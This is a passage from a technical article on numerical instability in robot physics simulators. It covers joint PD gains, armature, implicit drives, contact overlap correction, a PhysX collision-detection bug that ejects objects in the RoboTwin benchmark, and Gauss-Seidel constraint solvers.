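Both terms of the condition are divided by the inertia, which varies greatly along a limb. A straight leg of 4 kilograms and 0.8 metres, treated as a uniform rod, has an inertia of roughly 0.85 kilogram square metres about the hip. A foot of 0.5 kilograms and 0.15 metres has an inertia of roughly 0.004 kilogram square metres about the ankle. With the gains and timestep of the example, the left side of the condition is 0.06 for the hip and 14 for the ankle.

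NVIDIA's *Articulation and Robot Simulation Stability Guide* therefore recommends making a rough estimate of a joint's natural frequency from the lighter of the two bodies it connects, possibly together with the links attached to that body. The estimate also depends on the robot's pose, because a folded arm has less inertia about the shoulder than an outstretched one.

One solution is to give each joint its own gains. *A Comparison of Action Spaces for Learning Manipulation Tasks* (2019) scales kp by the mass of the links that the joint moves, and sets kd to critical damping or h × kp, whichever is smaller. With kd = h × kp, the left side of the stability condition becomes 3h²kp/I, so the cap on kd keeps a joint stable only if the scaling of kp keeps hω below about 1.15.

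Computer animators had met the same problem. In *Stable Proportional-Derivative Controllers*, Tan, Liu and Turk (2011) proposed a controller that tolerates high gains at long timesteps. They explain that with an ordinary controller, a single gain for a whole character can be too low for the trunk and so high for the hand that the hand starts to shake. Animators therefore had to tune the gains of a character with 42 degrees of freedom one at a time. The tail of a toy mouse, a long chain of light links, was even harder. High gains quickly made the simulation diverge, while gains low enough to be stable failed to bring the mouse to its specified poses on time.

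### What a shorter timestep and added armature cost

Halving the timestep to 2.5 milliseconds reduces the left side of the condition from 5.25 to about 2.6, which makes the joint stable. It also doubles the number of physics steps per simulated second. NVIDIA notes that a simulation often stays stable with fewer solver iterations once the timestep is shorter, so reducing the iterations may recover some of the added computing time.

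Armature does the same by increasing the joint's inertia. Adding 0.02 kilogram square metres triples the inertia and reduces the left side to 1.75 at the same 5-millisecond timestep. This takes no extra computing time, but the same torque now accelerates the joint only a third as fast. A simulated leg with this joint therefore starts and reverses more slowly than the real one, unless the real joint also has the added inertia.

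When a motor drives a joint through reduction gears, its rotor adds its inertia, multiplied by the square of the gear ratio, to the joint's. MuJoCo calls this added inertia armature. mjlab's *Actuators*, part of the documentation for a library that trains robots in MuJoCo, gives data for a hip motor of the Unitree G1 humanoid. The rotor's inertia is 0.0000489 kilogram square metres, and the gears reduce its speed about 14.3-fold. The armature is about 0.0102 kilogram square metres, including small contributions from the gears. If the joint in the example had this motor, the left side would be 2.6, about the same as after halving the timestep. Leaving out the armature would make the model less accurate and less stable.

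Not every armature value has such a basis. NVIDIA suggests either calculating it from the motor or starting at about ten times the present value, and the second method can easily overshoot the real inertia. If a robot file specifies no armature, Isaac Sim uses 0 with PhysX and 0.1 with Newton, a newer engine it also supports, according to NVIDIA's documentation. The Newton default is about ten times the value for the G1's hip motor, so a policy trained with it would control a far more sluggish robot than the real one.

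mjlab also shows how to derive the gains from the armature. Its example sets a natural frequency of 10 oscillations per second and twice critical damping, counting only the motor's inertia. In the stability condition, those gains allow a timestep of up to 7.5 milliseconds. The links add inertia that the calculation left out, which gives a single joint a further margin.

### Torques held over a whole control step

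The calculations so far assume a new torque at every timestep. If the simulator instead computes the torque only when the policy acts, the joint receives the same torque for a whole control step. Let H be the length of that control step. Under a constant torque, the velocity changes by H × torque/I and the angle by the old velocity times H plus ½H(H + h) × torque/I. Stability then requires two things:

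hH kp/I + 2H kd/I < 4

kd > ½(H − h)kp

When H equals h, the first line is the original condition and the second requires only some damping. A longer hold makes both conditions stricter. The first line limits the damping because a braking torque that lasts too long reverses the joint's motion. The second sets a minimum for the damping because holding the spring torque constant adds energy that the damping has to remove.

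With 0.02 of added armature, the left side of the first line was 1.75 and the joint was comfortably stable. With a control step of 20 milliseconds, or four timesteps, the left side rises to 7 and the joint diverges. If the torque changes at every timestep, any kd up to 11.75 is stable, but if it changes only once per control step, kd must lie between 0.75 and 2.75. Critical damping corresponds to a kd of about 3.5, which is above that range. Shortening the physics timestep without shortening the control step hardly helps, since even an infinitely short timestep would only shift the range to between 1 and 3.

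Holding only the target angle constant for a control step, as is usual, doesn't affect the joint's own stability. When mjlab simulates communication delays, it likewise delays only the policy's command. The controller continues to use fresh measurements of the joint, as the electronics on a real robot do.

### Evaluating the control law at the end of the step

A controller can also avoid the overshoot by using the state that the joint will have at the end of the step. Tan and colleagues call their version stable PD control. It predicts the final angle from the present velocity, and the final velocity from the still unknown acceleration a. With x as the angle measured from a fixed target and v as the angular velocity, the torque is

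−kp(x + hv) − kd(v + ha)

Setting this equal to Ia and solving for the acceleration gives

a = −[kp x + (kd + h kp)v] / (I + h kd)

The joint behaves like an ordinary PD joint with damping kd + h kp and inertia I + h kd. In the example, the extra inertia h kd is 0.025 kilogram square metres, slightly more than the armature that stabilised the joint earlier. Unlike armature, this extra inertia approaches zero as the timestep does.

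Tan and colleagues require kd to be at least h × kp, which is 0.5 in the example. They tested the method with four integrators, including explicit Euler and RK4, but list no test with semi-implicit Euler. With the modified inertia and damping, the stability condition for semi-implicit Euler becomes 3h²kp < 4I + 2h kd. If kd is at the required minimum, this holds only when hω < 2. For it to hold at arbitrarily high gains, kd must be at least 1.5 × h × kp, a value they used in one demonstration.

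In their main comparison, an ordinary controller and a stable PD controller each made a two-link pendulum follow a moving target at a timestep of 1/60 second. Both were stable at a kp of 30 and 300. At 3,000 and 30,000, the ordinary controller made the simulation diverge, while stable PD control kept the largest error below 0.02 radians. They also used a timestep of 33 milliseconds to simulate characters kicking and catching balls. Earlier work on such characters had needed 0.67 milliseconds.

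For a robot with many joints, the method has to solve for all the accelerations together. This needs extra computation if the simulator is closed and doesn't expose its calculations. Tan and colleagues offer practical experience but no proof that the method remains stable. *Linear Time Stable PD Controllers for Physics-based Character Animation* presents a faster algorithm and reports that it improved the speed and quality of reinforcement learning for animated characters.

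PhysX builds a similar idea into its joint drives. In Niklas, in *Damping of a Revolute Joint*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a company engineer explains that the drive computes its torque from both the angle and the velocity at the end of the step. For one joint this gives a final velocity of

v₁ = (I v₀ − h kp x₀) / (I + h kd + h²kp)

As kp increases, v₁ approaches −x₀/h, the velocity that brings the joint to its target in one step. A PhysX developer quoted in *PD Controller Implementation in Gym API* likewise wrote in 2019 that very large gains turn the drive into a rigid constraint rather than making it unstable.

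The table shows the result of one 5-millisecond step for the original joint, which starts at its target with a velocity of 1 radian per second.

| How the torque is computed | Velocity after the step (rad/s) | Kinetic energy relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously (exact motion) | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| From the state at the start of the step | −1.5 | 225% |
| Stable PD control | 0.21 | 5% |
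| Implicit drive | 0.27 | 7% |

Both remedies avoid adding energy, but they don't follow the exact motion closely. Over longer periods, an implicit drive usually damps oscillations more than its settings specify. Niklas moved a single beam on a motorised joint in PhysX and found the motion much more damped than in a Matlab model with a timestep of 0.1 milliseconds. The results became comparable when he used the same timestep in PhysX.

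An implicit drive can still cause problems in a whole robot, where other constraints compete with it. NVIDIA advises against letting hω go far above 1 even for these drives, especially in a gripper, and recommends realistic torque limits. In *Physics causing jumps on humanoid robot on flat ground*, MrOCW reported that a simulated humanoid jumped without apparent cause. Someone replied that the jumps came from the coupling between its joint drives, which in the G1 model supplied with Isaac Sim had very high stiffness and no damping by default, and suggested lowering the stiffness and adding some damping.

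In MuJoCo, stability can depend on whether the user sets damping in the joint or in the motor. According to mjlab, MuJoCo's Euler integrator treats joint damping implicitly but motor damping explicitly. The joint in the example would therefore diverge with its kd of 5 set in the motor but be stable with the same value set in the joint. mjlab avoids this problem with MuJoCo's implicitfast integrator, which treats both kinds of damping implicitly. That integrator still treats the spring term, kp, explicitly, and only MuJoCo's new discrete integrator treats it implicitly.

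### The 5-millisecond limit of 2021

These implicit methods don't help if separate code computes the torque and passes only the result to the engine. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem with ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Its motors drive the joints through elastic elements that are hard to model, so the researchers used a neural network to predict the torques from the position commands. Their policy acted 50 times per second, with four timesteps of 5 milliseconds per action. They wanted the longest possible timestep but could not go above 5 milliseconds. (The paper says "smaller than", but its argument only makes sense with "larger than".) They attributed the limit to instability in the network rather than in the physics simulation.

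That limit applied to one learned motor model, so it doesn't establish how long a timestep PhysX can handle. When Rudin and colleagues trained a smaller robot, the Unitree A1, they removed the motor model and lowered the gains. Four steps of 5 milliseconds remain a common setting in 2026, including for robots without a learned motor model.

Current software offers both approaches. Isaac Lab's *isaaclab.actuators* recommends the engine's implicit drives as generally more accurate at long timesteps, but includes two kinds of learned motor model. mjlab also supports learned models and warns that they are less robust numerically than its built-in motors, because the integrator can't calculate how their torque varies with velocity. Isaac Sim now has motor models that run unchanged in Isaac Lab. NVIDIA's *Newton Actuators* states that these models run outside the physics engine. They therefore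 lose the implicit drive's damping. At Isaac Sim's default of 60 steps per second, the left side of the condition would be 19 for the example joint, almost five times the limit.

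## Contacts that return more energy than they receive

The simplest model of a contact is a spring that acts only while two bodies overlap, pushing them apart with a force proportional to the depth of the overlap. The spring acts for only about half an oscillation, and contact usually begins and ends partway through a step, so semi-implicit Euler's energy errors need not cancel as they do on an ordinary spring. A body can then bounce off with several times its incoming energy, even at a timestep where an ordinary spring of the same stiffness would be stable.

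### A spring that only pushes

Suppose a body moves towards a floor at speed v and is exactly at the surface when a step begins. The contact force is still zero, so the body continues at full speed, and the next sample finds it at depth vh. The engine applies the force for that depth throughout the following step, which changes the velocity to

v₁ = v − hω²(vh) = v(1 − h²ω²)

At hω = 1.8 this velocity is −2.24v. By the end of the step the body is already 1.24vh above the floor, so the contact ends after one push. The body leaves at 2.24 times its entry speed, with 5 times the kinetic energy it had on entry. An ordinary spring would start pulling at this point and remove the excess energy.

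A 1-kilogram body simulated with a timestep of 5 milliseconds reaches hω = 1.8 on a floor with a stiffness of about 130,000 newtons per metre. That is a reasonable stiffness for a floor, since the body's weight alone would compress it by less than a tenth of a millimetre. If the body arrives at 1 metre per second, it can sink 5 millimetres before the engine detects the contact. The floor then pushes with 648 newtons for 5 milliseconds, which raises the body's kinetic energy from 0.5 to 2.5 joules.

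The energy gain depends on when during the time step the body hits the floor. If it reaches the surface partway through a step, its first sampled position inside the floor is less than 5 millimetres deep, so the first push is weaker.

| Depth at the first sample inside the floor | Speed on leaving | Energy relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 2.24 m/s | 5.0 |
| 4 mm | 1.59 m/s | 2.5 |
| 3 mm | 0.94 m/s | 0.9 |
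| 2 mm | 0.63 m/s | 0.4 |
| 1 mm | 1.44 m/s | 2.1 |

From the two shallowest depths, the first push is too weak to drive the body out, so the body receives a second one. A lossless spring should return the body at 1 metre per second in every row. If all arrival moments are equally likely, the energy after the bounce averages about 2.1 times the energy before, so the losses do not offset the gains.

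The quantity S, which semi-implicit Euler conserves exactly on a spring, gives a general formula. Let s be the fraction of the entry step that the body spends below the surface, and u the fraction of the exit step that it spends above it. Equating S on entry and exit gives

energy after / energy before = [1 − h²ω²s(1 − s)] / [1 − h²ω²u(1 − u)]

The ratio cannot exceed 1/(1 − h²ω²/4), which is 5.3 at hω = 1.8 and 1.07 at hω = 0.5. For the body in the example, a timestep of 1 millisecond would limit the gain to about 3%.

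Adding a damper to the contact can make the rebound worse. If the engine computes the damping force from the velocity at the start of the step, the damper also pushes against the incoming body for the whole step, and v₁ becomes v(1 − h²ω² − hb/m). With hω = 1.8 and hb/m = 0.3, an ordinary damped spring would still be stable, but the body leaves the floor with 2.54 times its entry speed and 6.5 times its entry energy.

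MuJoCo's documentation describes another problem with contacts of this type. Their force depends only on position and velocity, so it doesn't account for other forces on the body, such as a motor pressing a foot into the ground. Each step therefore introduces an error that later steps have to correct, which leads to instability. MuJoCo's own solver takes the other forces into account. Its new discrete integrator also has a safeguard, on by default, against contact springs too stiff for the timestep, which would otherwise "rebound on impact". It replaces them with the stiffest spring that does not rebound.

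### Overlap correction and separation speed

Many engines treat the contact as a hard constraint instead of a spring, and compute the impulse that stops the bodies from approaching. That impulse leaves any existing overlap in place, so the engine also has to push the bodies apart.

To remove a fraction β of an overlap d in one step, the bodies must separate at the speed

βd/h

This method is a form of Baumgarte stabilisation, which feeds a constraint's position error back into its equation of motion. ODE and Bullet call β the error reduction parameter, or ERP. An ERP of 1 removes the whole overlap in one step, and 0.2 removes a fifth of it.

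The body keeps this speed. After one step the overlap is smaller and requires a lower separation speed, but a contact cannot pull, so nothing slows the body down. A body that started at rest leaves with a kinetic energy of ½m(βd/h)². A rigid contact stores no energy in its overlap, so all of this energy comes from numerical error. By contrast, in a joint that has drifted apart, the engine can pull as well as push, and it slows the parts again as the gap closes.

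An ordinary landing causes at most a small gain. A body that arrives at speed v is at most vh deep at the first sample, where h is the time step. If the engine corrects a fraction β of that depth per step, the correction speed is at most βv. With β below 1, the correction alone makes the body leave more slowly than it arrived. The body can leave slightly faster if the engine adds the correction to the rebound of a bouncy material. For example, if the material returns 90% of the approach speed and β is 0.2, the body can leave at up to 1.1 times its approach speed.

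A violent ejection therefore requires a deeper overlap than the approach speed alone would produce. A user may have placed two bodies inside each other, a motor may have pressed them together over many steps, or the engine may have measured the overlap wrongly. The depth of such an overlap may be the same at any timestep, in which case a shorter timestep with β fixed makes the ejection faster. With β = 0.2 and a timestep of 4 milliseconds, a body 20 millimetres deep leaves at 1 metre per second. At 1 millisecond it leaves at 4 metres per second, with 16 times the energy. Shortening the timestep thus reduces the overlaps caused by fast motion but makes bodies separate faster from overlaps with other causes. To keep the separation speed constant, the user would have to reduce β in proportion to the timestep.

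A forum post by JJJK, in *What parameters to tune to stabilize collisions*, shows how hard the cause can be to find. JJJK wanted to train a humanoid in Bullet to open a door, and set the contact ERP to 0.9. As the humanoid made random movements, it shot into the air at seemingly random moments. Changing the timestep, the number of solver iterations and the ERP appeared to delay the launches but never stopped them. They ended when JJJK switched to another humanoid model, whose collision shapes covered only small areas near the joints. Nobody in the thread established why the switch worked. The smaller shapes point to overlaps between body parts as the cause, but another user noted that the new model also had joint limits, which the old one lacked.

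In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) started a simulated can 20 millimetres deep in the floor of a basket and let Bullet push it out with a timestep of 4 milliseconds. The can reached 1.02 metres per second with Bullet's default ERP and 10.22 with an ERP of 0.8. Bullet's collision margins add 2 millimetres to the overlap, so the formula predicts 4.4 metres per second for an ERP of 0.8, less than half the measured speed. The formula assumes a single contact pushing through the centre of mass, but the can and the basket consist of 22 and 54 convex pieces (solid shapes without hollows), so several contacts may have pushed at once.

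Zhou and colleagues also ran a scene in which a heavy cube lands on a light one. In PhysX, with a timestep of 2 milliseconds, the overlap reached 32 millimetres and the light cube shot out at 63 metres per second. A speed of 16 metres per second would have been enough to remove the whole overlap in one step. The high speed alone doesn't prove that energy was created, because a heavy cube can pass some of its energy to a light one. But no body went much faster than 3 metres per second in the same scene in MuJoCo or in Rigid IPC, a simulator that guarantees that bodies don't intersect at the end of a step.

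### Slower correction and earlier contacts

PhysX lets the user cap the speed at which it separates overlapping bodies. With a cap of 1 metre per second, removing a 20-millimetre overlap takes 20 milliseconds, or five steps of 4 milliseconds. A 10-gram can would leave with 5 millijoules of kinetic energy, compared with 125 if the engine removed the overlap in one step. The exit speed can still exceed the cap. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, a test tube left its rack at 4.31, 1.88 and 0.62 metres per second with caps of 3, 1 and 0.3.

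An engine can also correct the positions separately from the velocities. It computes a temporary velocity that moves the bodies apart, applies it to their positions for one step and then discards it, so the bodies separate without keeping the speed. Moving a body upwards still increases its potential energy, but raising a 10-gram can by 20 millimetres adds only 2 millijoules. The correction can also push a body into a neighbour on the other side.

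MuJoCo removes overlaps gradually. For each contact it calculates a target acceleration,

target acceleration = −b × velocity − k × overlap

MuJoCo's documentation compares this to Baumgarte stabilisation, except that the formula changes the problem the solver works on instead of adding a force directly. The user chooses a time constant T and a damping ratio, and MuJoCo derives b and k from them. *MuJoCo Integration*, part of the Newton engine's documentation, gives the defaults as 0.02 seconds for T and 1 for the damping ratio, which is critical damping.

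If a single contact follows this target exactly and gravity is negligible, a body that starts at rest at depth d accelerates for a time T and reaches a top speed of d/(2.72 T). The target would then slow the body, but the contact cannot pull, so the body leaves at about its top speed. This speed does not depend on the timestep. For an overlap of 20 millimetres, it is 0.37 metres per second. Zhou and colleagues measured 1.05 metres per second for the can in the basket, so the estimate is too low for a shape with many contacts. Their measured speed is still well below the 4.20 metres per second at which PhysX pushed the can out of the same overlap. MuJoCo does not accept a time constant shorter than two timesteps. When the researchers turned this check off and set the time constant to 4 milliseconds or less, the scene diverged.

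Engines can also prevent many overlaps from forming. The *integration parameters* page in the documentation for Rapier, another engine, describes contacts that the engine creates shortly before two objects touch, so that the solver can stop them at the surface. For fast or thin objects, MuJoCo has an option that sweeps each shape along its path to find collisions within the next step. Neither method helps when bodies overlap from the start or when an overlap exists only in the engine's calculations.

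### How SimuGuard detects and replays ejections

PhysX's documentation has long included a warning that bodies created in overlap may separate violently. Zhou and colleagues investigated how often such ejections determine the results of benchmarks, the standard sets of simulated tasks on which researchers compare policies. Their tool, SimuGuard, runs alongside the evaluation programs of five benchmarks and records the motor commands, the contacts and the motion of every body at each physics step. An ejection begins within a single step, between two camera frames, so a video shows an object flying off but not what launched it.

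SimuGuard first checks for sudden motion at a contact. An object becomes a candidate if it has touched something in the past 40 milliseconds, is moving faster than 0.5 metres per second and has changed velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second within one 4-millisecond step. It must then travel at least 4 centimetres within 240 milliseconds and either fly freely or keep colliding violently with its container.

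SimuGuard uses two further tests to rule out ordinary explanations. It discards an event unless the object moves more than 1.5 times as fast as it would from falling. In a task of throwing bottles into a bin, this test removed all 20 events that SimuGuard had initially flagged. SimuGuard also discards an event if the robot could have moved the object through another one, for example by shoving a basket and so moving the bread inside it.

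These tests compare speeds and do not calculate an energy residual. They can therefore flag an object that moves unusually fast even when the simulation has created no energy, so the researchers had people review flagged episodes. The tests would also miss an error that adds energy slowly.

To find out whether an ejection changed the outcome, SimuGuard replays the episode by rebuilding the scene and repeating the recorded motor commands from the first step. A replay started partway through drifts away from the original motion because PhysX cannot fully restore its internal contact data. The replay must also reproduce anything else that affects the result, which on the LIBERO benchmark includes the constraint solver's initial guess. All 400 episodes replayed with this guess matched the recordings exactly, but none of the 33 replayed without it did.

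The researchers could then repeat an episode with one parameter changed. They usually changed it 0.1 seconds before the first ejection, so everything up to that point stayed identical. Any difference in the outcome must come from the changed parameter. However, the replay repeats the policy's old commands, so the policy does not react to the new situation.

### A can thrown out of a basket

Most of the experiments used RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots that runs on PhysX with a timestep of 4 milliseconds. In one episode, a policy called LingBot-VA placed a 10-gram can in a basket and let go. The can was drifting at 0.2 metres per second when its speed jumped to 22 metres per second within one timestep, although no part of the robot was touching it. It gained 2.4 joules of kinetic energy, enough to lift it more than 20 metres. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark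 recorded a failure.

PhysX was correcting an overlap between the can and the basket wall that did not exist. It had reported an overlap of 27.5 millimetres, but one step earlier the two pieces involved had been 21 millimetres apart. Across 99 ejections in this task, the median reported overlap was 21.5 millimetres, yet the can moved less than 1 millimetre in the step where the overlap appeared. In the 35 episodes that the researchers traced, the pieces were typically 15 millimetres apart.

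The error came from the collision detection. PhysX finds the closest points of two convex pieces with the GJK algorithm, which builds triangles from the corners of the shapes. It rejects a triangle as degenerate, meaning too thin to use, if the square of twice its area is at most 2⁻²³, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, with lengths in metres. Because this threshold is fixed, small triangles fail the test even when they are not thin. For example, a right-angled triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimetres fails. The search then stops early and returns the wrong points. As a result, the engine selects the far side of a wall piece and reports the gap plus the thickness of the piece as an overlap.

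RoboTwin uses PhysX 5.3.1, which has the old threshold. Version 5.4.0 lowered it to 2⁻⁴⁶. Zhou and colleagues ran PhysX's contact code on recorded positions outside the simulator. The old threshold reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced, and the new one produced none. Four real contacts had the same depth with both thresholds.

A false contact alone would not have thrown the can so far. PhysX also applied a correction meant to remove the whole overlap within one step, which requires a speed of 5.4 metres per second for an overlap of 21.5 millimetres. The can's velocity typically changed by 4.36 metres per second, so dividing the overlap by the step length is roughly right for the typical case. The same calculation gives far too low a speed for the fastest case, where removing 27.5 millimetres in one step requires only 6.9 metres per second, less than a third of the speed the can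 reached.

### A stress test of the correction settings

The researchers placed the can in the basket at 300 positions and orientations, without a robot, to study the correction separately from the false contact. Almost all of these placements started with a real overlap of at least 5 millimetres. They counted the can as thrown if it reached at least 1 metre per second and moved at least 4 centimetres. The energies in the table follow from the can's exit speed and mass.

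| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed (m/s) | Kinetic energy (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 | 385 |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 | 2,350 |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 | 1,410 |
| PhysX, separation capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 | 9 |
| PhysX, separation capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 | 0.1 |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 | 2 |
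| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 | 20 |

Making the can heavier reduced its speed only slightly, so it left with about six times the energy. This is consistent with a correction that sets a speed and applies whatever impulse is needed to reach it. Raising the solver's position iterations from 10 to 32 and its velocity iterations from 1 to 8 nearly doubled the exit speed, probably because more iterations bring the solver closer to the separation set by the correction, even when that separation is excessive.

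With RoboTwin's settings, the typical exit speed also rose sharply with depth, from 0.13 metres per second for overlaps below 10 millimetres to 9.4 metres per second for deeper ones. A few harmless collisions in a trial run are therefore weak evidence of how the engine will handle a deep overlap.

Replays of the recorded episodes gave a similar ranking. LingBot-VA had failed the basket task in 21 episodes with an ejection. Capping the separation speed at 1 metre per second shortly before the ejection turned 18 of these failures into successes. Using the heavier can turned 14 into successes, and using the extra solver iterations turned 12, although the can still reached a typical peak speed of 11.2 metres per second with the extra iterations.

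Reducing the contact offset, the distance at which PhysX begins to compute a contact between two shapes, also helped. Lowering it from 10 millimetres to 1 for the can and the basket turned 19 of the 21 failures into successes, because PhysX then ignored most of the distant pieces it would have handled incorrectly. The change helped less when stacking three bowls, where it fixed only 4 of 12 failed episodes, because nested bowls have pieces closer together than any practical offset.

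### The effect on success rates

The ejections were concentrated in five RoboTwin tasks that involve putting objects into thin-walled containers or stacking bowls. LingBot-VA failed 44 times in 260 attempts at these tasks, and 40 of the failures contained an ejection. On the other 45 tasks, only 12 of 146 failures did.

An episode can contain an ejection and still fail for another reason. When the researchers capped the separation speed of only the ejected object for 0.3 seconds, 21 of the 40 failures became successes. Of the 19 successes that contained an ejection, 10 became failures, as some of the cans had originally flown up and landed back in the basket. Together, these changes raised LingBot-VA's success rate from 83.1% to 87.3%. The same cap changed none of the outcomes in 133 episodes without an ejection.

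Repairing the collision detection gave a clearer result. The researchers changed only the triangle threshold and reran LingBot-VA on the five tasks. It succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, compared with 89 in the original engine, and episodes with an ejection fell from 12 to 0. HyVLA, a policy that acts on camera images and written instructions, improved from 90 to 94 successes in its first 100 episodes and from 179 to 196 in another 200. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's results barely changed, going from 721 to 719 successes in 780 episodes.

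Keeping the separation cap on throughout an episode worked less well because it also affects ordinary contacts. LingBot-VA got better at stacking bowls, but it succeeded at placing objects in a basket only 10 times out of 20, down from 18 out of 20.

RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations failed in the same way. Before testing a policy on a scene, the benchmark runs a program that knows the exact position of every object, and it skips the scene if this program fails. In the can task it skipped 22 scenes, 16 of which had an ejection, and 13 of those demonstrations succeeded once the researchers capped the separation speed. The simulator error therefore also affected which scenes counted towards the policies' scores.

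The demonstrations are also good evidence that the policies' ejections were accidental. A fixed program cannot learn to exploit an error, but it triggered this one while carrying out the task as intended. The benchmark gave no credit for throwing the can, and five robotics engineers who reviewed 40 of the events judged that the robot had been acting sensibly beforehand in 38 of them.

The repair may also make the benchmark a better guide to real performance. The researchers compared five policies on the container tasks and on a physical two-armed robot. With the repaired engine, the rank correlation between the two sets of results, where 1 means the same order, rose from 0.40 to 0.97. The evidence is limited because each policy had only 30 attempts on the real robot and several scores were close. For example, a single success separated LingBot-VA from the runner-up.

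### False contacts and stored overlaps in other benchmarks

Lowering the threshold does not remove every false contact. RoboDojo and RoboLab run PhysX on a GPU, where different code computes the contacts. In one RoboLab step, the reported overlap between a bottle and a robot finger rose from none to 30 millimetres while the bottle moved 0.1 millimetres, and the bottle left at 2.64 metres per second. The researchers have not traced the cause of these errors. In two RoboDojo cases they examined, the false contact disappeared when they ran PhysX on the CPU.

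MuJoCo can also report a false contact, but its gradual correction limits the consequences. In a LIBERO task, it calculated an overlap of 243 millimetres between a mug and part of a microwave oven, although its own distance measurement gave 1.4 millimetres. The mug slipped out of the gripper at 1.57 metres per second, and the episode failed despite the slower correction. Across the audit, SimuGuard flagged only 2 of 400 LIBERO episodes and 5 of 300 on RoboCasa, another MuJoCo benchmark, and none of the objects exceeded 1.6 metres per second.

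LIBERO also contains real overlaps, with objects starting partly inside the floor or a table in 650 of its 2,000 supplied starting arrangements. In one, a bottle of salad dressing starts 37.7 millimetres deep in the floor, a carton of milk 34.8 millimetres and a tin of soup 23.6 millimetres. MuJoCo pushes them out at 1.38, 1.27 and 0.86 metres per second, almost exactly in proportion to their depths. Removing the deepest overlap in a single 2-millisecond step would have required a speed of almost 19 metres per second.

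These small jumps hardly affect the scores, because the objects come to rest before the policy starts to act. The tested policy succeeded in 96.2% of the episodes that began with a jump and in 94.8% of the others. A training program that rewards an object's speed or height from the first step would also reward these jumps.

SimuGuard's reliability varies widely between benchmarks. In the RoboTwin can task, the five engineers judged 37 of 40 detected events physically implausible and found nothing wrong in 20 difficult comparison clips. One of the researchers checked 200 flagged episodes on RoboLab and RoboDojo, of which only an estimated 26% and 30%, respectively, were real errors. Common false alarms on RoboLab included a shelf rack sliding on a table and objects dropping at the start of an episode. The reviewer found only one missed error in 200 unflagged episodes.

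The depth of the reported overlap helps separate real errors from false alarms. On RoboDojo, 24 of the 38 checked flags with an overlap of at least 3 millimetres were real, compared with 8 of the 62 with a shallower overlap. On RoboLab, a simple speed limit performed about as well as the more elaborate SimuGuard on a measure that combines false alarms and missed events, but the researchers had tuned that limit on the same episodes they used to judge it.

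## Constraint solvers stopped too early

Because contact and joint forces depend on one another, most engines start with a guess at the forces, improve it in repeated passes, and stop after a fixed number of passes. If the forces are still far from correct, bodies usually sink into each other or joints stretch, and the simulation loses energy. It gains energy if the engine later turns the remaining error into speed, or if the starting guess came from conditions that have since changed.

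### Correcting one contact at a time

The usual method is projected Gauss-Seidel. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) lists versions of it in Bullet, ODE, PhysX, Chrono and MuJoCo. The solver starts at the first contact and calculates the impulse that would stop the two bodies from approaching if no other impulse changed. If that impulse would pull the bodies together, the solver sets it to zero. It also limits friction to what the contact's pressure allows. These two adjustments are the "projection". The solver then moves to the next contact, and the correction there disturbs the first one again. One round of all the contacts and joints is called a pass.

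Consider a heavy box of mass M on a light box of mass m, which stands on the floor. In a step of length h, gravity gives both boxes a downward velocity of gh. Let p be the impulse from the floor and q the impulse between the boxes. The light box stops if

p = mgh + q

and the boxes move at the same velocity if

q = p M/(M + m)

The exact solution is q = Mgh and p = (M + m)gh. The solver applies the two formulas in turn. In each pass, the first formula gives p the same error as q, and the second reduces the error in q to M/(M + m) times its previous value.

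| Mass ratio M : m | Error left after 10 passes | Passes needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.1% | 7 |
| 10 : 1 | 38.6% | 49 |
| 100 : 1 | 90.5% | 463 |
| 1,000 : 1 | 99.0% | 4,608 |

Convergence is slow at high mass ratios because the light box moves easily, so the correction between the boxes mostly pushes it down and hardly holds the heavy one up. If the boxes swap places, so that the lower one is 100 times heavier, a single pass reduces the error to 1%.

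The finding that ten passes are enough for typical robot models in MuJoCo therefore doesn't carry over to a robot that stands on a light object or presses a heavy tool onto one. Besides unequal masses, Beker and colleagues name long lever arms and nearly duplicate contacts as causes of slow convergence. In *From Compliant to Rigid Contact Simulation* (2024), projected Gauss-Seidel stalled on a pile of boxes weighing between 1 and 10,000 kilograms, and on a falling humanoid with a mass ratio of only 10.

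### Starting from the previous step's forces

A resting stack needs the same forces in every step, so an engine can use the previous step's forces as its first guess, which is called warm starting. *Sparsity Exploitation of Accelerated Modulus-Based Gauss-Seidel Method for Interactive Rigid Body Simulations* (2019) describes a typical arrangement, with warm starting and ten passes per step.

Warm starting makes a large difference when a 100-kilogram box rests on a 1-kilogram box and the solver makes ten passes per 5-millisecond timestep. If the solver starts every step from zero and the engine doesn't correct overlaps, the stack sinks into the floor, accelerating to a steady 0.47 metres per second. With warm starting, the stack sinks 3.8 millimetres, rises a little and settles at a depth of 2.3 millimetres. Each step continues from the previous step's solution, so the solver makes 2,000 passes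 on nearly the same problem in one simulated second.

Warm starting becomes harmful when the forces change abruptly. Suppose the stack is at rest with the correct forces and a robot hand takes the full weight of the heavy box within one step. The correct impulse between the boxes is now zero, but the solver starts from the old value, and ten passes remove less than a tenth of it. Both boxes leave the floor at 0.044 metres per second, with about 0.1 joules of energy that nothing in the model supplied. If the solver had started from zero, the first pass would have found the exact answer. Forces kept from earlier steps can also push apart two bodies that no longer press on each other but are still close enough for the engine to list the contact.

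MuJoCo reduces this risk by comparing the old forces with zero forces before the first pass and starting from whichever fits the new step better. In the example it would start from zero. Rapier multiplies the old impulses by a factor between 0 and 1 that the user can set. The default is 1, so the impulses are reused in full.

### How an unfinished solution becomes added energy

Beker and colleagues show that, overlap correction aside, exact contact forces leave the bodies with the least kinetic energy at the end of the step. Without friction, each Gauss-Seidel correction lowers this energy or leaves it unchanged. A solver that starts from zero forces and stops early therefore leaves the bodies moving too fast, but with no more kinetic energy than gravity, motors and their earlier motion would have given them without contact.

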